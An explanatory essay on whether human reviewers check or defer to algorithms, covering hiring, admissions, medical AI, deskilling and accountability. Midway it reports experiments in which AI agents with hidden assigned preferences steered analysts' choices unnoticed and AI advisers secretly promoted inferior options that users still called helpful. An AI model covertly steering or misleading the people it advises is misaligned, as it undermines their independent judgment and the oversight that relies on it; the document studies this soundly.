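In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could override them. The study compared how long hires stayed, which is only one measure of a good hire but matters in jobs with high turnover. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If most overrides had been based on useful information that the test missed, these workers should have stayed longer.

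A study of recruiters is more favourable to human judgment, although it measures a different outcome, whether qualified men and women had an equal chance of selection. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested candidates, and the recruiter could consult its list or skip it and search the database herself. Recruiters working alone treated the sexes more equally than the AI did, and recruiters who looked at the AI's list before doing their own search treated them most equally.

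The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result. The portal also has no record of who got each job, so the study cannot show whether the fairer lists contained better candidates.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Most of these studies test what happens when people see a score, but Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters which score they see. Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which would be especially worrying if the choice of model determined who got a university place.

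The researchers worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic and wanted another way to help admissions officers decide where to direct their attention. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. On early applicants for the year of the experiment, the models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, higher than those of most risk tools used in courts.

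Officers saw the prediction as a number from 1 to 10, showing which tenth of applicants the person fell into. The two models gave different numbers to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's number to display, and officers did not know which model it came from. Because neither model was clearly better, the researchers were not knowingly giving anyone a score from a worse model, which would have been unethical.

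They called the quantity they wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity:

sensitivity = chance of admission with the higher score − chance of admission with the lower score

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 percent of these when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If officers relied heavily on the scores, one would expect the difference to grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart, but it did not. Showing the higher score also had no clear effect on admission among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

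The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But so few of these applicants got in that one point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result is therefore strong evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the choice of model made no difference to anyone.

Officers admitted high-scoring applicants much more often than low-scoring ones. This would happen even if they never looked at the score, because the models were trained to predict the university's own choices. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers ignored the score or considered it while allowing for its imprecision.

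The experiment also cannot show that officers chose well. Low sensitivity means that a decision is independent of the displayed score, which can be for good or bad reasons. An officer who ignored the scores and drew names from a hat would have a sensitivity of zero, as would one who always favoured the children of former students. Lee and colleagues chose a measure that does not require a correct answer, because a university wants many things from a class of students and people disagree about which matter most.

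An office that wants an independent check on its model should find the result encouraging, because staff who are less swayed by the score are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. If the model is good, however, they are ignoring useful information. The office therefore also needs to know in which cases its staff resist the score.

### When an override is likely to help

Private information is the best reason to expect an override to help, but only if it predicts the outcome. An office can check this by recording the fact behind each override and comparing it with what happened. A note saying "the wages belong to another person with the same name" would probably pass this check, while "seemed honest at interview" might not. These records would also reveal facts that the office could add to the model, although some, such as what a caller has just said, may be hard to turn into data.

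People also need to learn how their overrides turn out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told immediately whether each prediction was right. People did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns predictions rather than overrides, and none of the field studies varied only the feedback.

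Outside a laboratory, feedback on overrides is often one-sided. A judge who releases a defendant despite a recommendation to jail him will hear about it if he commits a crime. If she jails him despite a recommendation to release him, nobody will know whether he would have committed one. She may therefore learn to be too cautious. A benefits office can partly avoid this problem by investigating a random sample of claims, regardless of the model's output or the caseworker's opinion.

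Feedback is only as reliable as the outcome it is based on. In Colorado, the score had no detectable effect on how often people reported the same children again, so the agency's own records would not have shown the benefit found in hospital records. Reports depend on who happens to be watching a family, while a child with a broken arm usually goes to hospital whether or not anyone suspects abuse. Allegheny County measured success by whether the agency later opened a case, which is less independent than hospital records because the same agency makes that decision.

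Even a good measure can mislead an office that uses it only once. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 considered whether people might change how they use an algorithm as they get used to it. Virginia's judges did change, so a trial in their first few months with the score would have overestimated its lasting influence.

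## Do reviewers check the machine or defer to it?

At the looser threshold, the benefits office's model flags 100 claims, 60 of them wrongly. Suppose the office pursues a flagged claim only if a caseworker approves it, and she rejects 10 percent of the wrong flags and 5 percent of the right ones. She spares six innocent claimants and lets two overpayments go. She approves the other 54 wrong flags, so the office still pursues those claimants.

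This caseworker would do well on Meehl's count of correct overrides, because six of her eight overrides were correct, but that count leaves out the 54 wrong flags she approved. The table compares her with two other invented reviewers.

| | Mostly defers | Picks at random | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 60 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Right flags rejected, out of 40 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
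| Total overrides | 8 | 40 | 52 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 75% | 60% | 92% |
| People still wrongly pursued | 54 | 36 | 12 |

A reviewer who checks the flags should reject wrong ones more often than right ones. The difference between those two rates is a better sign of checking than the share of her overrides that are correct. It is 70 percentage points for the careful reviewer, 5 for the one who mostly defers, and zero for the one who picks at random. The random reviewer never opens a file, but most of her overrides are correct because most of the flags are wrong.

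### Why people stop checking

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer aid that was usually but not always right. These participants missed events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better.

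Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced such errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to have covered. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Paying less attention can be a reasonable way to use limited time. On average, the number of checks it takes to find one error is

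1 / (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors that a check detects)

Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and detects half of all errors. If 60 percent of flags are wrong, the caseworker needs an average of 3.3 checks, or 50 minutes, to find one error. If only 1 percent are wrong, she needs an average of 200 checks, or 50 hours. The more accurate the machine is, the less reason she has to check. If she stops checking, she will approve one wrong flag in every 100, which is bad for that claimant but much better than approving 54.

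When 60 of every 100 flags are wrong, the caseworker has good reason to check them, but she may not know the error rate is that high. Unless somebody tells her how the investigations turned out, she can't tell which of the flags she approved were wrong.

### Wrong advice in medical experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a suggested rating and showed it to the radiologists, who believed it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

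| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, but don't include their accuracy without any. Some of the drop may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped, so the table probably exaggerates the harm from wrong ones. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

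Inexperienced readers may also gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on collapsed lungs, mentions a Taiwanese study in which AI improved accuracy most among the most junior readers. The people who most need a machine's advice therefore seem least able to tell when it is wrong.

Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable does not always stop them from deferring to it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had warned them. In a pathology study, an AI assistant improved readers' overall results but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases, which a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed.

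A system that once worked well may also deteriorate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians an AI for interpreting heart sounds and made it malfunction more and more. The physicians' diagnoses got worse as the AI did, even when the physicians were more accurate than the AI. Their higher accuracy means they cannot simply have been copying it, but its errors still affected them. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some may have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

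Reviewers can look at the evidence and still miss a mistake. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues. An AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease into two groups by their supposed sensitivity to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, the doctors also failed to notice that the treatment did nothing, even though patients recovered just as often without it.

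DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Viñas attributes it partly to causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. The doctors had seen the results and interpreted them in light of the AI's labels, so more time might not have helped.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between equally accurate predictions from an algorithm and from another participant. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Letting them monitor and adjust the recommendation made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose it. They were least likely to intervene when a recommendation was least accurate, and their involvement made the decisions worse overall.

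One possible reason is that the questions the algorithm was worst at were also hard for the participants. Sele and Chugunova expect results to vary with the algorithm's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether she can examine the information behind the recommendation. A caseworker who can read Anna's bank statements has an advantage that their participants may have lacked.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

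In all these experiments, a sufficiently good reviewer could have recognised the bad advice. But professionals also make choices where several answers are defensible, so there is no mistake to find. In October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of such choices by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

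Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to keep a subsidised advice service for its members. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts worked for about an hour with the AI agent Claude Code and had to make five decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a diagram of the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
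|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those using the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Offer it to everyone |

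For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about half the time. Let *d* be the share of decisions that would have gone whichever way the agent leaned, and suppose the analysts would have decided the rest the same way regardless. Half of the rest would still match the coin toss by luck, so

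*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86

which gives *d* = 0.72. On this simple assumption, the coin settled almost three-quarters of the decisions.

Forming an opinion first gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. On 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely mentioned why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick quotes the researchers' description of the agent's influence as "making the case for only one option".

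Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI agent's. Yet 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's preferences. People can be just as unaware of influences unrelated to AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers changed the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but unlike the students, the estate agents mostly didn't admit it.

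The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Those decisions determined how large the benefit of the service seemed, and the board had already said how large it needed to be, so much of the recommendation was settled before the analysts exercised their final authority over it.

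The 82 percent figure comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure. The trial also used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis, although according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Most importantly, the researchers told the agent to favor certain options. An ordinary agent might present the options more evenly, but it would not be neutral, since the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs even without assigned preferences.

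### When is deference a mistake?

The analysts had good reasons to rely on the agent. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who refused the agent's help to stay independent would probably have served the cooperative worse.

Researchers usually say that someone relies too much on a machine if she accepts wrong advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this definition requires a correct answer. The heart-sound trial had one, so physicians made a mistake when they accepted a faulty diagnosis despite being able to make a better one themselves. But an analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it made a defensible choice, and a colleague checking her work for errors would have found none.

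Deferring to the machine harms whoever expected an independent opinion. A board that hired five analysts to get five opinions might get the same opinion five times and take their agreement as confirmation. A caseworker does nothing wrong by not recalculating a payment by hand, because nobody expects her to. But if her office tells Anna that a person has considered whether the neighbour's €300 is income, the caseworker should have considered the question herself.

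The agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly for reasonable options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The researchers asked 233 people to make everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones.

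These advisers made the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five to eight times as high, yet more than three-quarters of the participants called them helpful. The participants were ordinary consumers with no duty to check the advice. But a benefits office that judges a system by whether its caseworkers find it helpful could also fail to notice that the system is making their decisions worse.

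### Approving an agent's work

An agent may make dozens of choices before a person sees any result. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This division of labour is often sensible, but it can leave the agent with a lot of influence over the result. The analysts in the farming trial divided the work in much the same way. They knew what question the cooperative wanted answered, but the agent's preferences about how to answer it largely determined the recommendation.

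Anthropic also found that people who know the subject succeed more often with the agent and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. This is compatible with the trial, where expertise gave little protection. An expert can see that a program doesn't work or that a result is absurd, but when a choice is reasonable, she has no sign that there was an alternative.

Agents are also working alone for longer. AgentLab's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that the longest Claude Code sessions (about one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The longer an agent works alone, the more choices a single approval has to cover.

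An organisation could require approval for every action instead. But if an agent asks permission 200 times and only one request is dangerous, the person approving them may well have stopped reading before that one arrives. She could approve routine actions automatically and save her attention for those that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending letters to claimants. This would protect her office from some disasters, but the choice of how to measure income would look routine, so she would not review it.

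Most experience with agents so far comes from programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's developer service. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but a caseworker has no such test for whether a payment to Anna counts as her income.

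### Why some people resist

Some reviewers don't defer to the machine. The judge in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment rejected its recommendation in 30 percent of cases, and the university admissions officers barely responded to the scores they saw. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (a narrowed heart valve), none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's advice. The group's average AUC rose only from 0.865 to 0.883, which could be chance. But those who accepted more of the advice generally improved more, so the cardiologists may have deferred too little.

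Some of these findings conflict less with the other experiments than they seem to. Reviewers can override the machine often and still check it poorly, as the invented reviewer who picks at random does. Judges also have evidence of their own, whereas the analysts knew little about the cooperative beyond what they and the agent found in its data.

The form of the advice may matter too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds during a conversation. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were easier to persuade. They apparently saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI could not be persuaded. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they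 already believe, so those who argued less had fewer reasons in mind for keeping their view.

When participants instead received a one-way message, the AI was no longer more persuasive than a supposed person. A risk score on a form is like that message, while an agent that discusses an analysis for an hour is more like the conversation. This difference could help explain why judges resist scores and analysts follow agents, but that is speculative because Tomaino compared AI with people, not with scores.

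### What might make reviewers check

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer may not stop them from deferring to it. Schlicker and colleagues required some physicians to decide first, but their performance still fell as the AI got worse. In Anthropic's trial, too, most analysts who had taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. People may easily abandon an opinion they have just formed, particularly if the machine offers arguments and they have none ready.

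Recording the first judgment is still useful, because it shows what the machine changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. It describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8 percent accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 percent afterwards. Averages this close could mean that few people changed their recommendations, or that the AI corrected many mistakes and caused about as many new ones. In the second case, a hospital might be able to find out when the AI helps and use it only then.

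Explanations can make matters worse, as Green warned. The agent in Anthropic's trial explained its preferences well enough that most analysts borrowed its reasons. The researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner thinks standing instructions could achieve much of this by making the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent person might decide differently. These ideas are sensible, but the trial tested only agents that argued for one side.

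Tomaino's results suggest asking reviewers to argue with the AI. Participants argued more when researchers told them the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to persuade it, and the AI's advantage then shrank. A benefits office could ask caseworkers to write down the best case against each flag before approving it. The office would have to decide which claims justify the extra time, and caseworkers might start writing the same objection on every file.

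DHInsights reports that training in critical thinking has reduced causal illusion. Training may therefore help people who misread evidence, though it may do less for those who never look at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that the benefit may be limited.

An office can test its reviewers by planting errors, for example by adding to the caseworkers' files 20 invented claims that it knows are wrongly flagged. Going by the earlier table, a careful reviewer would reject about 16 of them and one who mostly defers about 2, and the second would almost never match the first by luck. Planted errors also give people more to find, which makes checking feel less pointless. But Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists kept following suggestions even though 12 of 40 were wrong, so the office would probably have to tell caseworkers what they had missed. The invented claims would also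 have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or the test would be too easy.

The office can plant errors only where it knows the right answer. To find out whether caseworkers think for themselves about a contested question, it could copy Anthropic's coin toss by giving them old files like Anna's with an AI's opinion attached. The AI would argue in a random half of the files that the neighbour's money is income, and in the other half that it isn't. If the caseworkers' decisions mostly followed the argument they read, the office could not honestly tell claimants that a person had made up her own mind.

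## Does human expertise survive reliance on algorithms?

Lisanne Bainbridge, whose phrase "an impossible task" Green borrowed, also pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle whatever the machine cannot. The operator then gets little practice in the skills she will need when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that people who run automated systems need more training than before.

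Even a sensible division of claims could cause this problem in a benefits office. In the earlier example, the machine decided the 800 clear claims and caseworkers decided the 200 hard ones, getting 20 percent of them wrong where the machine would have gotten 30 percent wrong. But the caseworkers may have learned to decide hard claims by deciding many clear ones. If they lose that practice and their error rate also rises to 30 percent, the office will be paying for 200 reviews that no longer reduce the number of mistakes.

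Lost skill matters less when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A caseworker who has forgotten how to search payroll records can still see whether a payslip has Anna's name on it. But to check whether the neighbour's €300 is income, she has to work through the question herself. If she can no longer do that, her authority over the answer is formal rather than real.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, which differs from reviewing its work. The most direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine.

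### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

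Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients on days when the AI was off. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. On days when the AI was on, the figure was 25.3 percent. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would have credited it with a gain of about three percentage points, although the doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way.

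However, the patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and warning symptoms, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the best results beforehand had the largest fall, from 39.7 to 27.6 percent.

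*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, so this measure hardly counts against that result. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level. This is a better objection, since these growths are the most dangerous, but the doctors found only about 90 of them in the whole study.

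A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a growth, counted as an adenoma in the Polish study and as a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in the Norwegian one.

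| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. Among experienced doctors, a lasting fall as steep as the Polish one is unlikely, though the figures are only just precise enough to show this. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

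Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and kept waiting on days when none would appear. If so, their problem was with attention, and it might disappear once the AI was gone for good. Alternatively, stopping may have had little effect on the experienced Norwegians because the AI never improved their results and they may not have relied on it.

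A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, their unaided detection did not decline, and the better doctors improved. The team included developers of the AI system. The doctors might also have improved over three years without it.

None of these studies lasted as long as a career. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

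### Trainees who never learn

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Bastani and colleagues let high school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. These students scored 48 percent higher than other students on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. A version of the tutor designed to guide students rather than give them answers largely avoided the harm.

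Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to review an AI's work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

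How people use AI seems to affect how well they work without it. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for those who never had AI. The AI users chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand.

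AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports that surgical trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them an expert's movements did better than other trainees in tests without guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study of 12 radiology residents in which those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The surgical trainees still did the stitching themselves. A benefits office that buys a model to save its caseworkers time probably won't use it to teach, because it wants the model to do the work that new caseworkers would have learned from.

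### Which skills still matter?

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few drivers need to navigate without GPS, and Anna probably needn't worry if a caseworker can no longer calculate a payment by hand. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If the AI spots growths reliably, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

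In programming, one skill is losing value while another keeps it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent of those by people in software jobs and 29 percent of those by people in other jobs ended in verified success, meaning that there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the user got what they wanted. A background in programming therefore made only a modest difference.

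Knowledge of the subject made a larger difference. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and notice when it gets a case wrong. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for intermediate users through experts. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that an office might need competent reviewers more than top experts.

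Anthropic compared similar tasks, but an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert. Directing an agent successfully is also different from noticing its mistakes. Many of these experts presumably learned their subjects before they had agents, so the results cannot show whether people who use agents from the start will gain the same knowledge.

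Even a reviewer who keeps her skills may not use them independently. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the result influenced their choice. The estate agents who denied that listed prices had swayed them also had years of experience. Six mammogram readers are too few to settle much, but the failing AI in the heart-sound trial also worsened the diagnoses of physicians who were more accurate than it was. An office could therefore pay to keep its caseworkers skilled and still find that they defer to the algorithm.

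### Keeping reviewers in practice

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off, and that separate audits measure their performance with and without it. The audits are necessary because results achieved with AI can overstate a person's own skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did alone.

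Practising without AI may not be enough to preserve expertise. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If they had become less attentive rather than less skilled, more practice without AI might not have helped unless someone also told them what they were missing.

Practice on real cases also leads to mistakes. Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworkers 100 of the 800 clear claims to decide alone. They get 10 percent of these wrong, while the machine would get 2 percent wrong, so the practice causes eight extra mistakes. The practice makes up for these only if it keeps the error rate on the 200 hard claims at least four percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The office could avoid most of the extra mistakes by using old files, or by comparing each decision with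 the machine's before it takes effect, but it would still have to pay for the caseworkers' time.

Feedback on how people use AI has better experimental support, though not among professionals. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested it in an online experiment with 704 people practising fractions. Between problems, some participants saw how much AI help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. Awarding participants points for doing more of the work themselves had no detectable effect. A caseworker is paid to decide claims rather than to learn, so feedback about learning might affect her less.

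Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but they argue for these measures without reporting a trial. Rotation could mean moving a caseworker from one review queue to another, which might rest her attention, or having her alternate between reviewing the machine's decisions and making her own, which would give her more practice.

Pilots routinely use simulators to rehearse emergencies that they could not safely practise in the air. Planting false flags among a caseworker's files would be a simpler version of this. Yet in their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors cite research in which heavy automation had weakened airline pilots' manual flying skills. This suggests that occasional rehearsals may not fully replace everyday practice, although the pilots might have been worse without simulators. Scientific American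 quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Paying for skill or moving authority

An office that wants caseworkers to keep final authority must therefore pay for practice without knowing how well it will work. The expense is easiest to justify if practised caseworkers correct many of the machine's mistakes, or if the office must keep running when the machine breaks down. If even practised caseworkers make the results worse, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect of doctors, the office would be paying to preserve a skill it should seldom use.

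The office could instead let the machine decide most claims and give the rest to a small team of specialists. They would see enough hard claims to stay in practice, and training a few people costs less than training everyone. But the office would need a new way to find their successors, because specialists have until now learned the job as ordinary caseworkers.

Moving authority to the machine is also hard to reverse. The office has to pay every year to keep people skilled, but it may see the benefit only when the machine fails. To check whether the machine still decides hard claims well, someone has to decide a sample of them well without its help. Once its last experienced caseworkers retire, the office may have nobody who can do that.

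## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Suppose a caseworker approves the model's recommendation and Anna's benefit stops, although the neighbour's €300 was never her income. Someone who asks who is responsible may want to know who caused the mistake. The caseworker, the developers whose data had no field for other people's money, and the manager who chose the threshold all helped to cause it. But a person can help to cause a mistake without being to blame for it, as the neighbour did by paying money into Anna's account.

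Somebody also owes Anna an explanation, and that person need not be at fault. A new manager can explain her predecessor's decision. Somebody also owes Anna the missing payments and perhaps compensation for her trouble. Whoever pays need not be at fault either, since employers often have to pay for harm their staff do at work, however carefully they chose and trained them. When a file has one signature on it, it is easy to assume that the signer is responsible for all of these things.

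### When nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame. Normally we hold the operator responsible if a machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Both rules depend on control, because people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives.

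A machine that keeps learning while in use can break this link. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody can fairly be blamed.

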